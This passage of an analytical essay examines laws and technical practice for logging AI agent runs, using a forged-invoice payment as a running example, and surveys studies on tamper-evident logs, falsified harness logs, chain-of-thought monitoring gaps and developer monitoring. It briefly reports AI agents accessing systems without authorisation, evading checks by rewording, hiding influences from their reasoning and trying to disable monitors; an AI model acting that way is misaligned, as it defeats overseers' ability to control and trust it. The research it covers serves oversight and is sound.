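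California's rule for employers uses broader language. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, including data about individual applicants and employees. If an agent rejects a job applicant and the employer receives a summary of the agent's reasoning, that summary is an output. Of the American rules discussed here, this one is the most likely to cover reasoning, although employers can keep only what the developer makes available to them.

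Banks' five-year record-keeping rule for wire transfers covers the transfer but not the customer's reasons for making it, even when an AI agent moves the money. In April 2026 federal regulators revised their main guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Guda and colleagues report that the revised guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must manage those risks under their general practices.

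### California and New York on the largest developers

Two state laws specifically address dangerous AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. A developer that redacts part of a document it publishes under the law must keep the full text for five years.

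SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent breaking into a government data portal, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia in June 2026, would not necessarily qualify.

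New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterward. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, though the act's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter.

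Both laws depend on developers recognising critical incidents, which a developer may be unable to do without logs of its agents. The laws may therefore encourage logging indirectly, but neither requires developers to log ordinary runs or specifies what the logs must contain or how long they must be kept. A developer without logs could still report a loss of control on time if it learned of the incident from an outside source, such as a newspaper.

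### China's log periods, and how the laws compare

China required internet companies to keep logs long before it regulated AI. Rules issued in 2000 required them to keep certain records for 60 days and hand them over when the authorities asked. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, raised the minimum for network logs to six months. It applies to "network operators", which include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so it very likely covers a company that offers an agent online in China.

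The law requires operators to monitor and record how their networks run and what security incidents occur. These records would normally show that an agent connected to a bank's server at a certain time, but not necessarily what the model had read beforehand. Rules on labelling AI-generated content add another six-month minimum, which applies to the logs providers must keep of users who request and receive content without a visible label. The e-commerce law requires online marketplaces to keep transaction information for longer, at least three years.

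| Law | Who is bound | What they must record | For how long | Who may inspect | Does it include reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | National authorities or the AI Office | Not mentioned |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Orders, accounts and business communications | Mostly three or six years | The SEC, FINRA and state regulators | Not mentioned, and doubtful |
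| Regulation B | Lenders | Applications, the information used to evaluate them, and reasons for refusal | 25 months for consumer credit | The CFPB and other federal regulators | Arguably |
| California employment regulations | Employers | Data that an automated decision system used or produced | Four years | California's Civil Rights Department | Probably, if the employer has them |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Safety frameworks and critical incidents | Five years for text blacked out under SB 53 | State agencies | No |
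| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network activity and security incidents | At least six months | Police and other state bodies | Not mentioned |

None of the laws in the table applies to the purchasing agent unless it does business in China or the Commission keeps its strict view of general-purpose products. Tax law requires the distributor to keep the invoice and proof of payment, but not a record of why its agent accepted the new bank details. None of the laws mentions reasoning traces, though two might cover them because they were written broadly about data, without language models in mind.

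These laws also differ from discovery because they give regulators, not the supplier, the right to inspect the records. Under the AI Act, a provider must give an authority access to its logs in response to a reasoned request, so an inspector could in principle read them before anyone has suffered a loss. Few inspectors will have time to do so unless they receive a complaint.

### A broken record-keeping rule in a lawsuit

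If a company loses a record that one of these rules required it to keep, American courts do not automatically conclude that it also failed in its duty to preserve evidence, even when the record would have mattered in a later lawsuit against the company.

The committee that revised Rule 37 noted that record-keeping laws often serve purposes unrelated to a particular lawsuit, so breaking one does not by itself prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence for that lawsuit. A judge may still consider the violation along with the other circumstances, and a company that ignored a six-month rule will have trouble arguing that its record-keeping was careful.

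Courts have been more willing to help people whom a record-keeping rule was meant to protect. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), an applicant for a teaching job in Connecticut sued for discrimination. The school had destroyed hiring records that federal employment rules required it to keep. A federal appeals court held that breaking such a rule can support an inference that the missing records were unfavourable, if the person seeking the inference belongs to the class the rule protects and the records were relevant.

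A job applicant whom an agent rejects in California could make the same argument about a missing decision record. The distributor's supplier could not, because the employment rules are not meant to protect sellers of industrial parts. Even the applicant would have a harder case than in 2001, because Rule 37(e) now allows that inference from lost electronic records only if the loss was deliberate. If an employer carelessly let its agent's logs expire after a month, it would break the four-year rule, but the applicant would not get the inference.

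Some record-keeping laws include a preservation duty. California's employment rules require an employer that learns of a discrimination complaint to keep all relevant records until the case is over, even if that means keeping them for more than four years. Regulation B has a similar provision for a lender that knows it is under investigation. Europe's Product Liability Directive goes further and creates a presumption that a product is defective if it lacks a legally required logging function.

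In most cases, a record-keeping law helps a future litigant more simply, because a record that must be kept for at least six months will usually still exist when the duty to preserve it begins.

### Europe's limit on keeping everything

If record-keeping laws work better than preservation duties, a legislature could make every developer keep the full record of every agent run for a year or two. In the EU, such a law would be open to challenge under a line of judgments that began with *Digital Rights Ireland* in 2014.

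That case concerned a 2006 directive that made telephone and internet companies keep data about everyone's communications for six months to two years, so that the police could use it against serious crime. The data showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The EU Court of Justice struck the directive down. It held that storing such data interferes with people's privacy even if no one looks at it. The directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime, and it did not require the police to get approval from a court or an independent body before accessing the data.

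The Court's view of storage is close to the complaint that Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, made in New York. Judge Wang thought it decisive that her order did not let anyone watch him. A European judge would have had to treat the storage itself as needing justification.

Later judgments applied the same reasoning to national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the Court rejected general retention of communications data for fighting crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed exceptions, including general retention for a limited period when a country faces a serious threat to its national security. In *SpaceNet* (2022) it rejected a German law even though it required companies to keep most data for only ten weeks and location data for four. The Court was more lenient in 2024, when it accepted general retention of internet addresses in a case about a French scheme against online piracy, if companies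 store the addresses in a way that prevents anyone from building a detailed picture of a person's life.

Throughout these judgments, the Court has permitted a "quick freeze". When a crime is discovered, an authority can order a company to stop deleting data related to it. This is in effect a preservation order, so for communications data European law generally favors duties that begin only after something has gone wrong.

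There are good reasons to think agent logs differ from the data in these cases. Most of the cases rest on a directive about electronic communications services, which companies that sell agents do not usually provide. The AI Act requires logs to make systems safe, not to help the police look into people's lives. It requires them only for high-risk systems and lets data protection law shorten the six-month retention period. A log of payments to parts suppliers also contains little about anyone's private life beyond a clerk's working hours.

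The argument is much weaker when an agent acts for a private person. A household agent might answer a person's email, book her medical appointments and order her shopping, and its log would contain the text of her messages as well as the times she sent them. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court found that the directive had left the essence of the right to privacy intact, partly because it did not allow anyone to learn the content of communications. A law that made companies store the complete logs of everyone's personal agents could not be defended on that ground.

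The Court has also applied this reasoning beyond telephones. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU directive under which governments kept the booking records of all air passengers for five years. The Court accepted the first six months, but held that governments could not then keep the data of passengers who showed no sign of being a risk. It would very probably reject a general duty to keep personal agents' runs for years so that authorities could examine them later, but accept a six-month duty to keep the action logs of business agents in dangerous uses.

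The Commission's draft guidelines could accidentally make a consumer agent high-risk merely because its provider advertises it for everything. Article 19 would then require the provider to keep at least six months of logs from all of its users' private errands. The provider could avoid the conflict because Article 12 of the Act does not specify what a log contains. It could record that the agent opened a message and made a booking, with the times and the tools used, and leave out what the message said. That log would be much easier to defend before the Court in Luxembourg, but in a case like the distributor's it would omit the text of the forged email.

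## What a record must contain to show what an agent did

A log without the text of the forged email might satisfy the AI Act, but it would not help anyone find out why the distributor's agent treated the email as genuine. The sixth premise of the monitoring argument is that companies keep the records an overseer needs. We can test this premise by identifying what an investigator has to find out, then checking how much of that information the duty to preserve protects.

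### Six questions about one payment

| Question about 1 March | Records that would answer it | What a thin log tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What did the distributor tell the agent? | The system instructions and the clerk's prompt | The wording in force that day |
| What did the agent see? | The forged email as the model received it, other retrieved documents, the second agent's reply | Passages that the software dropped |
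| What did it do? | Tool calls with their arguments, results and times | Blocked attempts and retries |
| Under whose authority? | An approval, with the name of whoever gave it | The account number that the approval covered |
| Which model acted? | The exact release and its settings | A switch from the release requested to another one |
| Why? | The reasoning trace, read together with everything above | The real cause, if the trace omits it |

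Governments and developers now recommend a largely similar baseline. An agent's software should log inputs, tool calls, outputs, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and should protect the log against unnoticed changes.

Ezell and colleagues explain why the list has to be this long. They sort the causes of an incident into how developers built the system, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent handled it. A user's prompt helps explain only the circumstances, whereas the reasoning trace and the record of the agent's actions help explain all three. In handling the task, the purchasing agent may have overlooked the new account number, or noticed it without understanding what it meant. It may have weighed the risk and paid anyway, or chosen the old account but entered the new number. Each error needs a different fix, but the bank's payment record would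 look the same in every case.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log records. Suppose the distributor requires a person to approve any new bank details. If its log has no field for approvals, the log cannot show whether the agent broke that rule on 1 March. The missing field does not show that nobody approved the new details.

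The order of events matters too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, a reader cannot tell that sequence from one in which the agent kept rewording the message until it got past the check.

### A hash chain with three entries

Engineers who want to show that nobody has altered a log often use a hash chain. For each entry, the software computes a short code from the entry's content and the previous entry's code, so every code depends on all the entries before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find a different entry that gives the same code. In a toy version, a number stands for each entry's content, and the software multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number, and keeps the last three digits.

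| Entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the email with the new account | 512 | 7 × 0 + 512 = 512 | 512 |
| Second agent replies that the email is genuine | 268 | 7 × 512 + 268 = 3,852 | 852 |
| Agent pays $180,000 | 180 | 7 × 852 + 180 = 6,144 | 144 |

Suppose a manager later rewrites the second agent's reply as a warning, which changes its number to 269. The code for that entry becomes 853 and the final code becomes 151. If the manager deletes the reply instead, the final code becomes 764. In either case, anyone who wrote down 144 on 1 March can see that the record has changed.

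This protection works only if someone outside the manager's control has the 144. Otherwise the manager can recompute all the codes and present a consistent chain that ends in 151. He can also cut off the payment entry, which leaves a valid chain ending in 852. A digital signature shows whose key signed the entries, but it gives little protection if the manager can use that key.

Even with an outside copy of the final code, the chain cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote. Suppose that before paying, the agent asked the clerk about the new account, the clerk told it to wait, and the software failed to record the exchange. The codes would still be 512, 852 and 144, and every check would succeed, because the software computed the codes only from the entries it had.

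Tamper-evident logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and adds it to a tamper-evident record. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed protected their records this way.

### Checking the log against an outside record

A harness is the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen widely available agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model did not produce. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification.

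Such gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a popular harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

The gaps were found because a separate ledger, which the harness could not alter, recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. Checking the log and the ledger against each other shows which events are missing from the log and which logged events never happened. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tests covered only short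 programming tasks, and an agent that works in a mailbox and a payment system would need its own version of the ledger.

Careful reading was a poor substitute. The best of three AI models noticed 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37% of the altered logs. This should worry lawyers and their experts, who mostly test a document by reading it closely and questioning its author.

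A company doesn't always have to build its own ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and each matched their ledger byte for byte. The distributor could use the developer's API log in the same way, unless the calls were made under zero data retention. The bank's records can confirm the payment and the mail server's logs can confirm the email, but neither shows what happened in between.

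Cost is not a good reason to do without an outside record. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked. At that ratio, the company in the earlier example, with 29 gigabytes of agent text a year, would need about 81 gigabytes for a ledger, which would cost about $1.60 a month to store. But the duty to preserve applies to such a ledger only if the company already has one.

### Identifiers that connect the records

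An investigator also has to know which entries in different logs belong to the same payment. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a set of fields for this. The record gives each session's identifier and, if another session started it, the identifier of that parent session. A further identifier covers the whole piece of work. The record also names the model requested, the model actually used, the person responsible and any human reviewer. The authors work for JFrog, a software company. Their paper describes a design but does not report how it performs in use.

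They point out that the identifier for a result often does not exist when the work begins. The bank issues a payment reference only when the agent pays, so the distributor's software has to add that reference afterwards to the records of the email search and the exchange with the second agent. Otherwise, the log may contain every step of the run but nothing that connects those steps to the missing $180,000.

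The problem is harder across companies. The second agent may have answered thousands of questions on 1 March. If the purchasing agent sent an identifier with its question and the second agent's operator logged it, the supplier's lawyer can demand the records of that run alone. If not, a later legal hold cannot add the identifier, so the lawyer has to match records by time and wording, or ask for a whole morning of other customers' data and face an objection that the demand is disproportionate.

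### What it takes to settle a claim

Suppose the distributor tells the court that a person approves every change to a supplier's bank details. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) would count this claim as auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the version of the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The records can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

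Zhao and colleagues assume in their proofs that the audited company writes its agent's log and may leave actions out, but never invents any. They also assume that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited company cannot alter that record.

The agent's log for March could be identical in two different cases. In the first, the agent changed bank details three times, each time with approval. In the second, it also made a fourth change that nobody approved, and the log omits that change. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in one case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

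A log written only by the audited company therefore cannot support a claim about everything its agent did. Signatures and hash chains do not change this, because they remain valid when the company never records an action. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the independent records must show approval of the details that matter. The clerk's request that the agent settle the week's invoices would not count, because the clerk never approved the new account number.

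Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. The distributor has to account for the whole month, but the supplier only has to show one unapproved change, provided the record of approvals is complete.

The assumption that companies never invent entries is generous, since Dai and colleagues made a harness invent them. Dropping the assumption would not help the distributor, because that would only add possible histories that fit the same log. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up records and have not tested it on a working agent.

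Their standard is also stricter than a civil court's. A verdict must be right for every history that fits the records, whereas a civil judge usually decides which side's account is more likely. A party can therefore win a lawsuit with a log that has gaps. The same log gives much less assurance to someone deciding whether the agent should keep paying invoices, because a payment missing from the log may be the dangerous one.

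According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a record needs labels that place events in the relevant legal category if it is to answer a yes-or-no question about them. It also needs the relation on which the answer depends, such as where some information came from or whether a permission was still valid.

In Janssen's main example, one agent is permitted to read confidential documents about a deal and another is permitted to send messages to a trading desk. The breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the desk, which a list of permitted actions cannot show. The distributor's log might likewise show that the agent read an email and then made a payment. To show that the agent paid an unverified account, the record has to mark the account number as unverified and show that the number in the payment came from that email.

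Janssen argues for the criterion by assuming a bare log that holds only actions, times and permissions, then showing that the answers to four such questions depend on information it lacks. This is nearly true by definition, and Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if real logs already contain the missing information. If the distributor's log includes the full text, a person can compare the two account numbers, and witnesses can explain the rest to a judge. The criterion matters more for software that has to reach a finding from the record alone. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would answer the same questions from increasingly detailed records, but has not yet reported results.

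### Why a reasoning trace may omit the cause

Even if the distributor can obtain a readable version of the reasoning trace, it may leave out what influenced the agent's decision to pay. Researchers test for such omissions by changing one detail in a prompt and, if the model's answer changes, checking whether the reasoning mentions that detail.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, ran such tests on seven reasoning models. The tasks included everyday choices such as booking a flight or picking a payment method. Some prompts told the model to act on an irrelevant detail and hide that it had done so. Another AI model read the reasoning and detected the influence in 60% to 94% of the answers that changed. When other prompts mentioned the same detail only in passing, it still changed answers, but detection fell by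 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 points in a third.

An ordinary instruction meant to keep the model focused reduced detection on the everyday choices from 16% to 5%, although the detail still influenced the answers. The researchers had also told the model doing the checking which detail to look for, an advantage that an investigator would lack.

Attacks on the purchasing agent could follow either pattern. A hidden instruction to pay the new account and say nothing would quite likely show up in the trace. A forged email that only looks convincing, with the right logo and a familiar sign-off, is more like the passing remark, because the agent might write in the trace that the supplier had changed banks without mentioning what made the email believable.

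One explanation is that models write down only the reasoning they need. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. It also cites evidence that models can keep producing "performative" reasoning after they have settled on an answer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this explanation is incomplete. They gave a small open-weight model difficult medical cases and looked at those in which it had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient and compared large samples of answers with and without it. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it, the fact must have influenced at least this fraction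 of the correct answers:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, for example, the fact influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never listed either as a factor. The researchers tested harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models.

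Reasoning traces still have value as evidence despite these findings. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 10,506 cases in which twelve open-weight models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. About 88% of the reasoning traces contained words related to the hint, compared with about 33% of the final answers. In roughly 12% of cases, neither contained such words. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear without any admission of influence, so the 88% figure may overstate how often traces acknowledge the hint. The gap between traces and answers is still large, and a company that keeps only its agent's final answers loses much of the available evidence.

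Traces also become more informative when the model has to work through several steps. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland split the influential detail into a chain of facts that the model had to connect, detection on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring a model's reasoning to be reliable, including that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks.

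A trace's contents are better evidence for a court than its omissions. A trace that mentions the changed account is strong evidence that the model detected it, but if the trace never mentions the account, the distributor cannot safely argue that the model missed it. Courts already consider people's emails as evidence, even though people also explain their motives incompletely.

### Running the agent again

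An expert who doubts the trace could rerun the agent to look for the cause, but a small random difference early in a run can change the steps that follow. If each of 20 steps had a 95% chance of coming out the same way, the whole run would repeat about 36% of the time. Saving the random seed helps, though small numerical differences between computations can still change a word.

The agent's surroundings will have changed as well. By June, the distributor may have corrected its supplier database, and the operator of the second agent may have updated its software. The expert can feed the model the tool results from 1 March instead of calling the tools again, but only if the log contains them in full. Ezell and colleagues write that the expert may also need the original software environment.

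With all of this in place, repeated runs can measure the agent's tendencies. Suppose it pays the forger in 70 of 100 runs when it receives the second agent's reassuring reply, and in 28 of 100 when it does not. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues use, the reply influenced at least (70 − 28) / 70, or 60%, of the payments made after the agent received it. American courts have considered this kind of evidence in drug and chemical cases, where some treat a doubling of risk as enough to show that the exposure probably caused the injury.

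Bürger and colleagues warn that such an experiment cannot show what caused any individual response, even with a thousand samples on each side. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

### What the duty to preserve secures

The sixth premise holds mainly for records that the distributor would have had if a clerk had made the payment. For most records specific to the agent, whether it holds depends on choices engineers made before 1 March. The table assumes that the distributor issues an effective hold on 10 March, when the clerk finds the error, and that nobody deleted anything before then.

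| Requirement | What would meet it | What the duty to preserve secures |
|---|---|---|
| The forged email | The message in the distributor's mailbox | Fully |
| Proof that the money left | The invoice and the bank's confirmation | Fully |
| What the distributor told the agent | The clerk's prompt and the instructions in force on 1 March | Only if already logged |
| What else the agent saw | Retrieved passages and the second agent's reply | Only if already logged |
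| How the agent acted | Tool calls with arguments, including blocked attempts | Only if already logged |
| Authority | An approval that names the new account number | Only if already logged |
| Model version | The exact release and settings | Only if already logged |
| Reasons | A readable reasoning trace | Only if already logged, and the trace may omit the real cause |
| Completeness | A matching record that the agent's software did not write | Only if somebody already keeps one |
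| Linkage | The same identifiers in every company's log | Only if already logged |
| Integrity | A hash chain whose final code an outsider holds | Not at all, though courts can punish tampering that comes to light |
| A repeatable run | Continued access to the same model and software environment | Not at all while the developer has no duty of its own |

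## The difference between keeping a record and watching an agent

A complete record of the purchasing agent's run would help everyone who later argued over the $180,000, but it would not have kept the money in the distributor's account. The monitoring argument's seventh premise is that someone reads the record in time to stop the payment, or at least the next one. The duty to preserve does not require anyone to read the record, so a company can comply fully with a legal hold by copying its logs to a locked folder that nobody opens.

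### A legal hold compared with monitoring

Monitoring software can review a run after the agent has acted, which engineers call asynchronous or offline monitoring. It can also check an action before it takes effect and block it. The table shows how both methods, and a legal hold, apply to the payment of 1 March.

| | Legal hold | Review after the run | Check before the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
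| When it acts | From 10 March, or from 25 April if the supplier's complaint is the first sign | Minutes or hours after the run | Before the bank receives the order |
| Which runs it covers | Those relevant to the dispute | All runs, or a sample | Every run that reaches the payment step |
| Who reads the record | Lawyers and experts, if the case gets that far | Usually an AI model, then a person if the model flags the run | Software, or a clerk who has to approve the payment |
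| What the reader looks for | Evidence for one side's claim or defence | Signs that the agent misbehaved or that somebody misused it | A broken rule, such as an unverified account number |
| Whether the reader can stop the agent | No | Not this payment, but possibly the next | Yes |

The agent can send the money in seconds. The FBI has a procedure for freezing fraudulent international transfers of $50,000 or more, but it has normally required victims to act within 72 hours. If the forger's account was abroad and a reviewer flagged the run within an hour, the distributor would have nearly three days to use that procedure, whereas a legal hold on 10 March would come six days too late.

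A legal hold also does not stop the agent. The distributor will presumably suspend it on 10 March, but only because of the lost money. If the supplier sues on 1 June, outsiders probably won't read the log until the second half of the year.

Monitoring often comes before the duty to preserve, but the monitoring argument needs the duty to come first. A company that monitors its agents learns of a likely dispute sooner, so its duty to preserve begins sooner. If a reviewer had caught the payment on the afternoon of 1 March, the duty would have begun that day, when every record of the run still existed.

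### What the developers watch

The developers' reports describe much more monitoring than preservation law would ever require, most of it directed at their own agents. In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that an AI model read the tool calls and the reasoning, looked for conduct that went against the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said that the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes, which would be quick enough to recall a bank transfer but not to prevent one.

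By October OpenAI had added more layers of monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, which are small programs that check a model's internal activations for warning signs. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, so one training run contains a great many agent runs.

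Unlike evidence-gathering, monitoring can use information that no legal hold could practically preserve. A model's activations take up too much space for a court to demand that they be routinely stored, but a probe can read them as the model computes them and save only a score.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also separates asynchronous monitoring from interventions that block an action. Asynchronous monitoring includes automated review of internal use and monitoring during training and evaluations. The blocking interventions include sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that can stop an agent. The report argues that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. That may explain why it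 describes internal monitoring at such length.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes self-assessment, a method Anthropic uses to detect misuse in customers' conversations. After each response, the software prompts Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude outputs the kind of harm, whether it refused, a one-sentence explanation of its assessment and a priority score for human review. The check takes little extra computation because the key/value tensors for the conversation are still in memory. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

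A 1% false-positive rate still gives reviewers a lot of work. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the check would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Reviewers need the priority scores to decide which flags to open first.

The purchasing run would probably not be among the flagged conversations. A clerk who asks an agent to settle the week's invoices has not made a harmful request, and the model assessing the conversation is the same one that just accepted the forged email. The developer also does not know the supplier's real account number. The distributor does, so it is in the best position to check the account number, and it can do so without AI.

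Outside reviewers have found gaps in both companies' monitoring, but people who watch agents can at least act on what they see. In July 2026, limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

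### Runs that nobody could sue over

Some of the runs that safety researchers most want to examine happen before a model has any customers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while only the developer's staff are using it. The paper gives the example of a model that tries to corrupt its successor.

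If a model in a sandbox tries and fails to switch off its monitor, nobody has suffered a loss and no lawsuit is foreseeable, just as when the purchasing agent almost paid a forged invoice. The developer may therefore legally delete the record the next day, unless another dispute or law requires keeping it.

Whether an AI agent's run has a victim can depend on an accident. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had let the models reach the internet. The owners of those systems might sue, so Anthropic probably has a duty to preserve the records. If the network had been set up correctly, the same attempts would have reached only simulated targets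 and the duty would probably never have arisen, but an overseer would still want to read about the attempts.

### Who may look, and on what terms

An opponent in a lawsuit usually reads records under a protective order, which limits who may see them and normally allows their use only in that case. Suppose the supplier's lawyer finds that the purchasing agent also sent payroll data to a stranger. She may have no legal claim over the leak, and the order may forbid her to tell the people who do. Florida bars its state courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, but most courts have more discretion. Even inside OpenAI, only a small legal and security team could open the chats preserved for the New York Times case.

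Regulators have more freedom to inspect records without a dispute. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can inspect a brokerage firm's records in a routine examination. But most companies that use agents have no regulator that routinely reads agent logs.

Outside evaluators have also begun working inside the two leading American developers since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

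These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company had the right to block publication, though it redacted nothing. But redaction can still leave outsiders with little to check. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), while Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

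In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December, on terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

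| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged | Two reports; it may use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently |
| METR | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with the monitoring records for that run | Independent reports, subject to redactions and possible delays |
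| Transluce | A few models with their raw reasoning, and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; redactions elsewhere |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

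Transcripts, raw reasoning and monitoring records are more useful than Slack messages to someone overseeing agents. Von Arx's criticism is still reasonable, because an assessor faced with millions of transcripts needs employees to point out which ones worried them. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, although Transluce may report what OpenAI refused.

These assessors work on training, testing and internal use, so none of them would normally see a distributor's invoices. Their published terms do not give them the power to stop an agent. Their strongest means of influence is probably Transluce's unredacted report, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay the release of a model.

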